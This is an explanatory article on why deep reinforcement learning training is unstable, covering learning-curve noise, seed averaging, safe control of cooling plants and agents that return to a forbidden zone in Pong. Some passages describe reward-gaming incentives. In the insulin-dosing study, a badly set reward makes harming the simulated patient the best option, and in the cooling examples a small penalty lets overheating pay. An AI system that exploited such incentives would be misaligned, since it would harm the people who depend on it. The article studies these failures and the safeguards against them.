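# Why deep reinforcement learning is unstable during training: unsafe actions, fluctuating learning curves and lost good policies

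## How an agent learns and what its learning curve shows

Deep reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a neural network learns by trial and error. The network acts, receives a number that scores the outcome, and adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring actions more likely. Engineers use it to play video games, steer robots, control energy systems and train language models. The method has a reputation for unstable training. An agent (the learning program) can take dangerous actions while it learns, its score can swing widely even as the trend rises, and it can lose a behaviour that worked well a few updates earlier.

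*Cat-like Jumping and Landing of Legged Robots in Low-gravity* (Rudin, Kolvenbach and colleagues, 2021) includes training curves that show this instability. SpaceBok, a 22-kilogram four-legged robot, has nothing to push against in free flight, so it must turn its body by swinging its feet, much as a falling cat does. In a two-dimensional simulation of this task, the reward climbed, fell abruptly, and then climbed again as the agent reached a working solution. The researchers gradually made the starting angles harder during training, which explains a slow decline in reward but not the sharp drop. In the three-dimensional task, the reward oscillated for up to 60 million simulated steps, and the agent found no solution until about 100 million steps, some four hours into the computation. Throughout the oscillations, the reward stayed below −0.4, roughly what a robot receives for doing nothing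 or shaking its legs at random.

Rudin and colleagues did not think this was random noise, because each peak spanned many updates. (At 100,000 steps per update, 60 million steps make 600 updates.) The policy with the lowest reward scored worse than an idle robot, but when they watched it, they found that it had learned to rotate the body with the feet, only in the wrong direction. The jumping and landing tasks, trained with the same algorithm, showed no such drops. In those tasks, a badly oriented robot crashes and receives a large penalty, which seems to have made the right direction easier to learn.

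### The parts of a learning agent

At each time step the agent receives a *state*, which for SpaceBok in three dimensions consists of the position and speed of each joint, the body's orientation and its rate of turn. The agent responds a hundred times a second with an *action*, a set of target positions for the joints. The simulator then moves the robot and returns a *reward*. Here the reward is mostly the negative of the angle the robot still has to turn, with small penalties for jerky motion and for commands that exceed the hardware's limits. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, and the next one starts from a new random orientation.

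The *return* is the sum of the rewards in one episode. Most algorithms maximise a discounted version, in which a reward k steps ahead counts γ^k times as much as one now. Rudin and colleagues set γ to 0.9995, so a reward 1,000 steps away keeps about 61% of its weight. They wanted a high value because some early policies stopped turning just short of the target, and a high γ gives more weight to the reward lost later through that error.

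The *policy* is the rule that turns a state into an action. SpaceBok's policy is a network with about 35,000 parameters that outputs a bell-shaped distribution, from which the agent draws an action. This randomness is one form of *exploration noise*. Without some of it, the agent would never discover that an action it does not currently favour leads to a higher return. Many agents also have a *critic*, a second network that estimates the return that will follow from a state or from an action in that state. Some keep a *replay buffer*, a store of past steps that they continue to learn from long afterwards.

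### How three kinds of algorithm update

The deep Q-network, or DQN, learns values and derives its policy from them. The network in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) takes the last four screen images of a game and outputs one number per available action. This number estimates the discounted return if the agent takes that action now and plays as well as possible afterwards. The agent usually takes the action with the highest number, called the *greedy* action, but in a small fraction of steps it picks an action at random. The algorithm stores every step in the replay buffer, then draws 32 stored steps at random and computes a target for each. The target is the reward received plus γ times the highest value the network gives to any action in the next state. The algorithm then changes the parameters slightly to move the network's estimates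 towards these targets. The greedy action in a state changes only when a different action gets the highest estimate, and if the top two estimates are nearly equal, a tiny parameter change is enough.

An algorithm can list a value for each joystick move but not for each joint position, because there are infinitely many. Actor-critic methods therefore train a policy network, the actor, alongside the critic. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) traces this design to an older scheme that alternates between evaluating the current policy and improving it. TD3, the algorithm from *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018), adds random noise to the action the actor proposes and stores the resulting step in a replay buffer. It then draws a random batch from the buffer and computes targets for the critics much as DQN does, but with the actor's own choice in the next state, plus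 a little noise, instead of the best action on a list. TD3 trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates to limit overestimation. Every few steps, it shifts the actor's parameters in the direction that raises a critic's estimate. The actor learns about the environment only through the critic, so errors in the critic's estimates can lead it to choose bad actions.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm used for SpaceBok, works in rounds. In the version described in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), several copies of the current policy run in parallel for a fixed number of steps to collect a batch of data. For each action, the algorithm estimates an *advantage*, which is how much better the results were than the critic had predicted. It then makes several passes over the batch, raising the probability of actions with positive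 advantage and lowering that of the others. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move far from the policy that collected the data. The updated policy then collects the next batch.

### Why this is harder than learning from labelled examples

A network that learns to recognise handwritten digits trains on a fixed set of images with fixed labels. In reinforcement learning, both the data and the labels change during training. Mnih and colleagues illustrate the changing data with an agent that can move left or right. If it rates moving left as the best action, most of its training samples come from the left-hand side, and if its preference switches to the right, most come from the right. An agent that starts to prefer a bad action therefore trains mostly on the situations that action leads to.

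The second difficulty is that DQN and TD3 compute their targets from the estimates of networks that are still being trained, so an overestimate in one state carries over into the targets of the states that lead to it. The usual remedies slow these feedback loops but don't remove them. A replay buffer mixes data from many past policies. TD3 computes its targets from copies of its networks, and each update moves a copy only a fraction τ of the way towards the current network. With τ at 0.005, a common setting, a copy needs about 140 updates to close half of a gap.

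Small changes to a policy can also have large effects, since one different action early in an episode leads to different states from then on. Mnih and colleagues gave this as the reason the average score was so noisy on Breakout and Seaquest. They preferred to track the network's predicted value on a fixed set of states, which rose much more smoothly. But the agent may not earn the reward that the network predicts.

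### Measurement noise and real change

Each point on a learning curve is an estimate from a limited number of episodes. *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (2021) uses a typical protocol. Every 5,000 steps of a million-step run, the agent plays 10 episodes without exploration noise, and the plot shows their average.

Suppose the returns of single episodes have a standard deviation of 300, which is plausible on a task where a good episode earns a few thousand and a fall ends the episode early. The mean of 10 episodes then has a standard error of 300/√10, or about 95, and the difference between two such means has a standard error of about 134. A drop of 150 from one evaluation to the next therefore does not show that the policy got worse. Even if the policy never changed, roughly a quarter of neighbouring points would differ by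 150 or more, or about fifty such jumps on a curve of 200 points. For a difference of 150 to be two standard errors from zero, each point must average 32 episodes.

How much this matters in practice depends on the task. In *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026) trained PPO on seven simulated control tasks, with 30 seeds each, and scored every policy from each run on the same 500 starting states. They then re-ranked each run's policies using fewer episodes. With 5 episodes, the rank correlation with the 500-episode ranking was 0.84 on a lunar-landing task and 0.98 on a one-legged hopper. With 25, it was 0.93 and 0.99. A handful of episodes is evidently enough to tell an early policy from a late one, but it is much less useful for comparing neighbouring policies on a plateau, which is what people do when they ask whether a run has become unstable.

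Exploration noise also makes learning curves harder to interpret. Mnih and colleagues evaluated their agents with 5% random actions, so each point reflected those actions as well as the policy's own choices. Other studies skip separate evaluation and plot the returns of the training episodes, which takes no extra work. Echevarrieta and colleagues found that an average over the latest 50 training episodes mixes several successive policies, and that the curve often rose steadily while the true return was dropping, or showed the drop late.

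The fluctuation that these two effects do not explain is real change in the policy, and there is a lot of it. Echevarrieta and colleagues measured how far the current policy's score had fallen below the best so far, then divided that by the gap between the best score and the run's average to date. A value of 0 means that the current policy is the best yet, and 1 means that it has fallen to the average or below. The median was 0.02 on the lunar lander but 0.44 on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker. Each score was based on 500 episodes, so sampling error cannot explain much of the decline.

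*Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) removed all randomness from evaluation. Its DQN agent replayed the same 100 openings of a game at every evaluation. The score from any single opening fluctuated heavily throughout training, and the usual rising trend appeared only in the average of the 100 curves. Because the evaluation was deterministic, every fluctuation came from a change in the network.

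### What averages and smoothing hide

Most published curves average over runs with different random seeds, which can hide collapses in individual runs. For example, suppose ten runs have all reached a return of 1,000, and each then drops to 200 for a different tenth of the remaining training. At every moment nine runs are at 1,000 and one is at 200, so the mean curve stays flat at 920. The plot looks stable even though all ten runs collapsed and none ever had a steady return of 920. Smoothing can also hide a collapse within a single run. In a moving average over 20 checkpoints, a drop from 1,000 to 200 at one checkpoint appears as a dip of 40.

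The DQN agents in *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) illustrate the second effect. Over the last 20 of 501 checkpoints, the greedy return of a typical run still had a standard deviation of 5.1 to 21.0 points, depending on the variant and the task. The standard deviation for the paper's own method was at most 0.6, so swings as large as DQN's are not inherent to the tasks. The paper's final scores are averages over the last checkpoints, which removes most of this variation.

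Some runs can also collapse while others succeed. In *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026), which studies agents that learn a predictive model of their environment, five of eight runs with identical code collapsed. One seed collapsed on one type of graphics card but kept its return on another. The prediction error on held-out data kept improving through the collapse, so it gave no warning. A mean over those eight runs would show a mediocre agent, even though some runs were good and most were ruined. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) raises the same concern about language models, where averages over 11 or 12 runs can make a weak or inconsistent trend look robust.

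The meaning of the shaded band around a mean curve varies from paper to paper. *Density-Guided Bootstrap Boundaries for Latent World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shades one standard deviation across 10 seeds, and the 2021 actor-critic paper with the 10-episode protocol shades half a standard deviation. Others shade a 95% confidence interval for the mean. If ten runs have a standard deviation of 300, the band extends 300 to either side of the mean when it shows one standard deviation, 150 when it shows half, and about 215 when it shows the confidence interval. In each case the sample size is the number of seeds, because extra evaluation episodes or checkpoints from the same run are not independent runs.

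The confidence band around a learning curve can be badly wrong when it is computed from few seeds. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, compared confidence intervals from 3 and from 20 seeds. On two tasks the interval was narrower with 3 seeds, because the first three runs happened to produce similar results and the next 17 produced different ones.

### Plotting percentiles of whole runs

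In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) propose a replacement for the mean and its band. They trained PPO and soft actor-critic 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks and scored each run by its average return over all of training. Only about 32% of the score distributions were close enough to a bell curve to pass a normality test at the usual 5% level. Many distributions were lopsided, and some had two humps.

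The standard deviation is misleading when the distribution of scores has two peaks. On a task in which the agent must swing up a pendulum, about 30% of the PPO runs failed and scored near zero, but the range of one standard deviation around the mean left them out. In a simplified example, 70 runs score 800 and 30 score 0. The mean is 560 and the standard deviation is about 367, so the range is 193 to 927. It excludes every failed run, extends above the highest score, and is centred on a score that no run obtained.

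Their measure, *min-max IPR-90*, is the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the runs, divided by the range of possible returns on the task. If the possible range is unknown, the observed range is used instead. In the simplified example, the percentiles are 0 and 800 on a scale of 0 to 1,000, so the result is 80%. The companion plot, *run-wise percentile highlighting*, ranks whole runs by score and draws the actual curves of the 5th-, 50th- and 95th-percentile runs in bold, with the rest faint behind them. This avoids a problem with mean curves, which can follow a path that no run took.

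On 21 tasks where every method compared had at least some successful runs, the average min-max IPR-90 was 29% for PPO, 20% for soft actor-critic and 12% for TD-MPC, which plans with a learned model. Tanaka and Mahmood left out another 27 tasks because a method that fails every time also has a small spread, so a low value is a good sign only when the median is high. The largest value they found in supervised image tasks was 5%. On five Atari games, the value was 17% for DQN and 14% for its successor, Rainbow. Rainbow's near-worst runs beat DQN's near-best runs, but its results varied almost as much.

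The method needs many runs. With five, the 5th percentile is little more than the worst run, and for large language models even five may be too expensive. Tanaka and Mahmood also concede that the choice of 90% has no theoretical basis. A more basic limit for the study of instability is that min-max IPR-90 measures how far runs differ from one another, not how much each run swings. A hundred runs that all swung between 200 and 1,000 in the same proportions would score close to zero. The highlighted curves would show these swings if they lasted long enough, but Tanaka and Mahmood average each curve within 100 equal bins before plotting. For their PPO runs of 10 million steps, each bin covers 100,000 steps, so a collapse that begins and ends within one bin appears only as a shallow dip.

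## Cooling plants: why a learning controller issues unsafe setpoints

An agent that learns on a working cooling plant can overheat a room full of servers when its return drops during training, whereas the same drop with a simulated robot wastes only computing time. On a working plant, the actions the agent takes while learning therefore matter as much as its final policy.

Cooling plants usually have two levels of control. At the lower level, simple controllers each hold one quantity, such as a water temperature or a flow rate, at a target value called the *setpoint*. A common type, the PID controller, adjusts a valve or pump according to the current error, the error accumulated so far and how fast the error is changing. The upper level chooses the setpoints. In most buildings, hand-written rules do this. A learning agent replaces those rules and leaves the simple controllers in place, so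 it never has to learn how to work a valve. But if the agent chooses a bad setpoint, a PID controller will still hold the plant to it accurately.

A setpoint may lie outside its permitted range, which software can check before sending it. It may also lie inside the range and still lead to a dangerous temperature, which is much harder to rule out. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Green Data Center Cooling Control via Physics-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning*, derive the temperature at which a server hall settles from the conservation of energy. In simplified form,

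hall temperature = supply air temperature + heat / (heat capacity of air × air flow).

An agent can break a hall's temperature limit with a supply temperature and a fan speed that are each quite ordinary. Air takes up about 1 kilojoule per kilogram for each degree Celsius it warms. Suppose the servers give off 100 kW and the supply air is at 15 °C. If the fans deliver 15 kg of air per second, the air warms by about 7 °C and the hall settles at about 22 °C. At 5 kg per second, the air warms by 20 °C and the hall settles at 35 °C, above the 32 °C limit in most of the simulations by Wang and colleagues.

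### Trials in two commercial buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how Google, DeepMind and the building-controls company Trane deployed a reinforcement learning agent at a university and at a mixed-use site with a shopping centre, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Every five minutes the agent read 50 sensor values and set 12 quantities. These included the water temperature of each of three chillers (between about 4 and 11 °C), the cooling-tower temperature, a pump flow, a water pressure, and how many chillers, towers and pumps should run. Its reward was the negative of the plant's energy use.

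The agent used ten neural networks, rather than a policy network, to predict what would follow from any combination of settings over the next 15 minutes. At each step the program generated up to 100,000 combinations that satisfied 59 constraints on the actions themselves. It added one standard deviation of the ten predictions to each predicted sensor reading as a safety margin, and discarded combinations that then broke any of 24 limits. From the rest it chose the combination with the lowest predicted energy use, again after adding a standard deviation. In 5% of steps it explored instead, drawing at random from the remaining combinations and favouring those that looked promising but uncertain.

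The 59 action constraints always held, but the 24 sensor limits depended on accurate predictions. One standard deviation is also a thin margin. If the prediction errors followed a bell curve with that spread, a setting exactly at the margin would break the limit about 16% of the time.

The team therefore kept the old rules running as a fallback. The building management system could alter an unsafe command before it reached the equipment. Control went back to the rules if the agent broke a constraint by more than a tolerable amount, or if no permissible combination remained. Staff could also switch the agent off at any time. After any handover to the rules, a person had to switch the agent back on.

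Each trial lasted three months, with the agent and the rules in charge on alternate days. Luo and colleagues left out the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The agent used about 9% less energy than the rules at one site and 13% less at the other. At the one site whose constraint record they show, the agent broke the sensor limits about as often as the rules did, partly because some limits were too tight for either controller to meet. The researchers did not remove the safeguards one at a time, so we can't tell from the trials which ones mattered.

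A setpoint that looks unsafe can also be safe. At one point the supply water had to stay below 7.2 °C, but the agent set a chiller to 8.3 °C. The chiller's sensor read about 1.1 °C too high, so the water came out at the permitted temperature. A check against the nominal limit alone would have rejected this correct action.

### Untrained policies and exploration noise

The agent in those buildings started with months of logged data. A policy network that starts from random parameters has not learned from any data, so its first setpoints bear no useful relation to the room temperature. In simulations by Wang and colleagues, safety violations rose most steeply in the first ten days of training. *Safe reinforcement learning for multi-energy management systems with known constraint functions* (Ceusters, Ramirez Camargo and colleagues, 2022) simulated a site with boilers, a heat pump, solar panels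 and storage. The unprotected agent began at 35.5% of the performance it later reached.

Training reduces this problem, but exploration noise remains for as long as the agent explores. Suppose a policy has learned a sensible mean setpoint of 22 °C, adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2 °C, and must stay below 27 °C. The limit is (27 − 22)/2 = 2.5 standard deviations from the mean, so each decision has a 0.62% chance of exceeding it. An agent that decides every 15 minutes makes 96 decisions a day. If the draws are independent, the chance of at least one violation in a day is

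1 − (1 − 0.0062)^96 ≈ 45%.

With one decision every five minutes, the chance of at least one violation per day would be about 83%. This chance depends heavily on the amount of noise. With a standard deviation of 1 °C, the limit is five standard deviations away, and the chance per day drops to about 3 in 100,000. An engineer can also prevent this type of violation by clipping the setpoint at 27 °C, but a combination of individually permitted settings can still produce an unsafe temperature.

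Forgetting can be a third cause. An agent can go back to a mistake it had stopped making, as one did in Pong when it returned to a forbidden zone after mastering the game.

### Penalties that come after the violation

Wang and colleagues found that penalising high temperatures in the reward did not stop a learning controller from overheating a simulated room. They used DDPG, an actor-critic method on which TD3 is based. The reward favoured temperatures near a target and low power use, with a penalty for leaving a band around the target. Over 50 simulated days, the agent made 4,800 decisions and, for some targets, violated the 32 °C limit more than 1,000 times. Some violations exceeded the limit by over 15 °C, even when the target was 21 °C.

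With a target of 21 °C, the penalty started at 22.5 °C, almost ten degrees below the safety limit. This margin was evidently not enough. A penalty changes the policy only after the agent has tried a bad action, and a critic needs many examples before it can predict which similar actions are also bad.

The size of the penalty is also hard to choose. Luo and colleagues found it very difficult to get specific values from the people who ran the buildings. If the penalty is too small, the controller can earn more reward by allowing overheating to save energy.

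An older study of insulin dosing shows how a badly chosen reward can encourage unsafe actions. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* (2020), Fox, Lee and colleagues trained soft actor-critic agents on simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The reward at each step was the negative of a medical risk score, so it was never positive. If blood glucose became dangerously low or high, the episode ended and the negative rewards stopped. With a constant risk of 25 and a discount factor of 0.99, for example, continuing forever is worth −25/(1 − 0.99) = −2,500 and ending the episode at once is worth about zero, so the agent would do best by letting the patient come to harm.

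Fox and colleagues added a penalty of 100,000 for ending an episode this way. On a subset of six patients, the share of ten-day tests with a catastrophic failure (glucose below 5 mg/dL) fell from 4.2% to 0.2%. This worked because the agent could fail many times in a simulator before anyone relied on it, which a controller that learns on site in a cooling plant can't do.

The choice of checkpoint mattered even more. When Fox and colleagues tested the last policy of each run, almost half of the tests ended in catastrophic failure. When they instead tested the policy with the lowest risk on separate validation data, nearly a fifth did. The rate dropped to 0.07% when they excluded every policy that had let glucose fall below 30 mg/dL in validation before choosing the lowest-risk one. The last policy is often a poor choice because a good policy can disappear quickly. A microgrid controller, for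 example, lost the best policy of its run two episodes after reaching it.

Rare failures are also easy to miss. Another version of the insulin agent failed in 20 of 9,000 ten-day tests, but none of those failures occurred in the first five test seeds, which covered more than 12 simulated years.

### Errors about actions the critic has rarely seen

Suppose a plant's logs contain only chilled-water setpoints between 6 and 7 °C, and that warmer water used less energy within this band. A critic network trained on these logs may extend the trend to the top of the permitted range, 11 °C. But energy use might start to rise at 8 °C because the fans have to move more air. An actor that follows this critic would still raise the setpoint towards 11 °C. The logs contain no data above 7 °C, so they could not correct the estimate until the plant had tried the setting.

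An agent that searches through a list of actions has a similar problem. If 100,000 candidates had independent prediction errors, the most favourable error would be more than four standard deviations from the average. Similar settings have similar errors, so the real effect is smaller, but the agent still tends to pick settings whose energy use the critic underestimates. This is why Luo and colleagues penalised actions on which their ten networks disagreed.

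The team ran into a related problem, though they do not report setpoints running to the ends of their range. The old rules had made many of the same choices throughout the logs, so the networks learned to predict energy use from the sensor readings and hardly used the actions. The usual measure of prediction error did not reveal this. The team found it by changing one action at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected, for example that running too many chillers at low load wastes energy. They then restricted each group of predictions to a small set of relevant inputs. Finally, they trained only on data from the agent's own operation, although the old rules had produced about ten times as much.

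*Zero-Shot Building Control* (Jeen and Cullen, 2022) describes a 2018 data centre test by Lazic and colleagues of an agent that learned from a few hours of deliberate variation in the controls. It used 10% less energy than an agent trained on about 50 times as much data from routine operation. The logs of a well-run plant are safe to collect, but they contain little information about actions that the old controller never took.

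### Slow temperatures

A room takes time to warm up, so a bad setpoint can look harmless at first. If the temperature approaches its new level with a time constant of one hour, only 1 − e^(−0.25), or 22%, of the change has happened when the agent makes its next decision 15 minutes later. A setpoint that will eventually warm the room by 8 °C has by then warmed it by less than 2 °C. The agent may take several other actions before the penalty comes, so the critic has to learn which action caused it.

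This problem was worse in the commercial plants. A chiller could not switch on and off more than once every two hours, so deciding whether to stop one required a forecast two hours ahead, but the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. Luo and colleagues therefore used a set of rules, instead of the learned part of the controller, to choose how many chillers to run. They did not have the controller choose the order in which chillers start and stop, because the effects of that order lasted for weeks.

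### Imitating the old controller and correcting each action

Wang and colleagues' method, *Safari*, addresses several of these causes. In the first stage, the policy network learns from logs to reproduce the conventional controller's setpoints, so it doesn't start with random behaviour. In their tests, agents trained this way reached a stable reward after about 50 days of operation, compared with around 400 for agents without this training.

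In the second stage, the agent learns on the plant while a safety layer checks every action. The layer predicts the hall temperature that the proposed setpoints would produce. If the prediction exceeds the limit, it looks for the permitted action closest to the agent's:

minimise ‖a′ − a‖² subject to predicted temperature(a′) ≤ limit,

where a is the agent's action and a′ the corrected one. The search takes at most 0.2 seconds. A small correction leaves most of what the agent has learned in place.

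The layer depends on its temperature model, which must be accurate in conditions that the safe logs do not contain. A neural network trained on those logs predicted poorly in those conditions. A model based on the physics of heat, with its one unknown parameter fitted to the same logs, had an average error below 0.9 °C.

In a 50-day simulation of a hall cooled by chilled water, DDPG with penalties alone produced roughly 500 violations. The first version of Safari, which assumes that the plant settles within each 15-minute period, also produced hundreds. The second version, which models the temperature while it is still changing, produced five. Both versions correct the controller's actions, so most of the benefit came from accounting for the plant's slow response.

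A harder test used workload data from a real data centre with 4,000 servers, where the heat changes within each control period:

| Controller | Average power (kW) | Violations | Median excess (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG with penalties | 79.5 | 3,446 | 4.46 |
| Safari, second version | 81.3 | 42 | 0.65 |
| Safari, third version | 82.2 | 18 | 0.34 |

The third version assumes that the servers' heat will rise as fast as it ever has in the records. With this assumption, the plant uses about 3% more power than with penalties alone, but still 26% less than under the conventional controller. The records of past increases cover only four days, so a load that rises faster than any in those records could still overheat the hall.

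### Learning on site after three hours

For buildings without useful logs, Jeen and Cullen propose PEARL, an agent that learns in the building itself after a three-hour commissioning period. During commissioning, each control takes a random walk within a conservative range, with a cap on the size of each step to protect the equipment. The agent fits a set of neural networks to the results, then uses them to simulate possible sequences of actions. It takes the first action of the best sequence and plans again. It retrains at the end of each day.

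Jeen and Cullen tested PEARL for a simulated year in each of three buildings. Compared with a rule-based controller, it cut emissions by 31% in a mixed-use building in Athens, but raised them by 16% in an office and by about 1% in a seminar centre. Only in the mixed-use building could the agent control air flow as well as temperature setpoints, and they suspect that simple rules are hard to beat when there is less to control.

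PEARL kept the building's daily average temperature between 19 and 24 °C on at least 98% of days. PPO without earlier training missed this range on 32% to 51% of days. Some competing agents had low emissions because they switched off the heating or cooling. A daily average for a whole building is a lenient test, because one room could overheat for an hour without changing the average much.

Trials in real buildings have been more modest. According to Jeen and Cullen, the 2018 data-centre agent cut cooling costs by 9% in tests lasting one day. In another trial they cite, an agent trained in a simulation of an office cut heating demand by 16.7% in the real building.

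### What a safety override does to learning

A simpler safety layer replaces the agent's action completely. Wang and colleagues tested one that switches to the coldest permitted air and the highest fan speed once the hall exceeds its temperature limit. It still allowed about 350 violations in 50 days because it didn't act before then.

Ceusters and colleagues check each action before the plant carries it out. Their *SafeFallback* method uses a rule-based action instead if the agent's action violates a known constraint. The agent then learns from two records, one of the safe action and one that penalises the rejected action. Their *GiveSafe* method needs no fallback rules. It penalises the rejected action and asks the agent for another until one passes. In simulation, SafeFallback started at 94.6% of the trained, unprotected agent's performance and eventually reached 102.9%. GiveSafe started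 at 82.8%. Both methods can guarantee safety only for constraints that a program can evaluate in advance, which is easier for an energy balance than for the temperature of a room an hour later.

In SafeFallback, the record for a rejected action pairs that action with the next state that the fallback action produced. Apart from the penalty, the critic therefore learns nothing true about what the rejected action would have done.

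*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines the general problem of learning when a safe controller can override the learner's actions. When the safe controller takes over, many different proposed actions lead to the same executed action and outcome, so the critic can't distinguish between them and the actor gets little information about which way to change. The sudden switch also creates a jump in the data that is hard for a network to fit.

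They tested this on a simulated cart that balances a pole. The safe controller always pulled the cart towards position 0, while the agent had to hold it at 0, 0.1 or 0.2 metres. When the target was 0.1 or 0.2 metres, the critic's error rose sharply. The safe controller took over on a smaller share of steps at first, but that share stopped falling after about 20,000 steps, and learning stalled. On more complex simulated robots, they report unstable learning and occasional divergence. They did not test a cooling plant, but the same conflict could arise there if the safe controller always cools to 20 °C and the cheapest safe temperature is 25 °C.

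Their alternative, *AutoSafe*, blends the two actions instead of switching between them:

executed action = (1 − λ) × agent's action + λ × safe action.

The weight λ is 0 when the system is well inside its safe region and rises to 1 at the boundary, where the safe controller takes over completely. The agent learns how steeply λ should rise. Because the blend is smooth, the critic's signal still reaches the actor during a partial intervention.

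Blending also reduces exploration noise near danger. In the earlier example, suppose the safe setpoint is 20 °C and λ is 0.38. The mean moves from 22 to about 21.2 °C, and the standard deviation shrinks from 2 to about 1.2 °C. The 27 °C limit is then 4.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the chance of exceeding it falls from 0.62% to about 2 in a million per decision.

Cao and colleagues compared AutoSafe with a hard takeover on four simulated tasks, with five seeds each:

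| Task | Return, hard takeover | Return, AutoSafe | Violations, hard takeover | Violations, AutoSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 384.5 ± 127.9 | 477.7 ± 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Blood glucose | −124.0 ± 4.1 | −131.2 ± 3.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Quadrotor | 17.5 ± 10.7 | 740.8 ± 27.2 | 50 | 0 |
| Four-legged robot | 1,880.5 ± 461.8 | 2,015.2 ± 757.7 | 0.2 | 0 |

The benefit is very large on the quadrotor. On the four-legged robot the difference is well within the variation between seeds, and on the glucose task the hard takeover did slightly better. A hard takeover therefore doesn't always harm learning, but the cart experiment suggests that it does when the safe controller and the task call for different actions. AutoSafe also needs a reliable safe controller, which in these tests came from a model of the system.

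*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) addresses another effect of takeovers, the bias they introduce into PPO's updates. PPO assumes that the current policy chose every action in its data, which is false when a recovery controller chose some of them. The usual correction divides by the probability density that the recovery controller assigned to its action, but a deterministic controller has no such density.

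Their solution leaves the recovery controller's steps out of the policy update but still counts the rewards that follow them in the return. The probability of an episode is the product of the probabilities of each action and each response of the environment. When the algorithm differentiates the logarithm of this product with respect to the policy's parameters, the recovery controller's factors disappear because they don't depend on those parameters. Only the factors for the policy's own actions remain, so the gradient estimate is unbiased for the two controllers working together.

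On its own, this correction gave the lowest reward of any variant Daneshmand and colleagues tried on a simulated two-legged runner. The full method, SafeExplorer, also gives the critic calculated targets during recoveries and trains the policy to imitate the recovery actions, but only when the recovery succeeded. It had 255, 43 and 21 times fewer training falls than PPO on three simulated robots, at similar or higher reward. These figures assume that a recovery controller already exists. When the falls from training that controller are included, the reductions are 21.3, 2.0 and 2.8 times. A cooling plant has an advantage because its old rules can serve as the recovery controller from the first day.

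## Pong: an agent that returns to the forbidden zone after mastering the game

A penalty can teach an agent to avoid a mistake only while the agent's training data includes examples of that mistake. Once the agent succeeds, it stops producing those examples and may start making the mistake again. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) reports this pattern in Pong, the Atari game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth.

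In this experiment, a catastrophe meant the agent's paddle coming close to the bottom of the screen, which is harmless in ordinary Pong. The researchers chose this rule because it is simple and because the agent can always avoid the zone by moving up in time. The agent used A3C, an actor-critic algorithm that learns from each short stretch of play once and keeps no replay buffer.

After a first phase under human supervision, the agent received a penalty each time it entered the zone. The penalty exceeded the best return of an unrestricted agent by 46. The widest possible win in Pong is worth 21 points, so nothing the agent could earn afterwards would make up for a visit to the zone. The penalties for cooling controllers may have been too small, but too small a penalty can't explain why this agent returned to the zone.

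The agent learned to avoid the zone most of the time. It had few catastrophes compared with an agent without any penalty, which had more than ten thousand. But its catastrophe rate settled at a low level above zero. Saunders and colleagues saw the same pattern in the Atari games Space Invaders and Road Runner, though they looked for the cause only in Pong.

### Bad luck or continued learning

Exploration noise might occasionally make even a well-trained A3C agent pick a catastrophic action, or further updates might change the policy until the action becomes likely again. Saunders and colleagues tested these explanations by switching off each factor in turn. They removed chance by making the agent always take its most probable action, and stopped learning by setting the learning rate, which scales each parameter change, to zero. Software intercepted the agent's catastrophic actions during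 this test, so the figures count attempts. The agent still received the penalty for each one.

| Choice of action | Learning | Attempted catastrophes per episode | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | On | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| Most probable action | On | 0.079 | 0.017 |
| Random draw | Off | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Most probable action | Off | 0 | 0 |

Continued learning explains most of the agent's attempts to enter the forbidden zone, and chance explains some of them. When the agent kept learning but no longer drew its actions at random, the rate rose from about one attempt in 83 episodes to one in 13. It would have fallen if chance were the main cause. Switching off learning cut the rate by three quarters when the agent still drew its actions at random, and to zero when it did not.

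Saunders and colleagues do not explain why the agent did worst when it learned without random choice. Random choice may have helped because the agent sometimes tries a bad action while it is still fairly unlikely, and the penalty then makes it less likely. An agent that always takes its top choice gets no penalty for a bad action until that action becomes its top choice, and may then repeat it until the updates make it less likely.

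They also tracked the probability of a catastrophic action in an ordinary A3C agent that had mastered the game. The probability kept moving between about one in a billion and 0.3. At 0.3, the agent would enter the forbidden zone within three opportunities about two thirds of the time.

These swings make the results with learning off harder to interpret. A frozen network keeps the policy it had at one moment, and one frozen while the probability was 0.3 would have done badly. Four averages can't show how much the results depend on when the network was frozen. Seeing no attempts also doesn't prove that the true rate is zero, since no attempts in 300 episodes, for example, would be compatible with a rate of up to 0.01.

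Setting the learning rate to zero also stops every effect of learning at once. One effect is that the agent forgets old lessons when the relevant data is missing. Another is churn, the constant change in preferred actions that almost every update causes. A third comes from the *entropy bonus*, a term in A3C's objective that favours policies which spread probability evenly. This term could by itself raise the probability of a neglected action. The test is good evidence that continued learning brings the agent back to the zone, but weaker evidence that the cause is catastrophic forgetting, as Saunders and colleagues propose. It also covers only one algorithm on one game.

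### How success removes failures from the data

In *catastrophic forgetting*, a network loses something it had learned because later training no longer includes examples of it. Researchers usually study this by training a network on one task and then on another. In Pong the task stays the same, but the training data changes as the agent improves.

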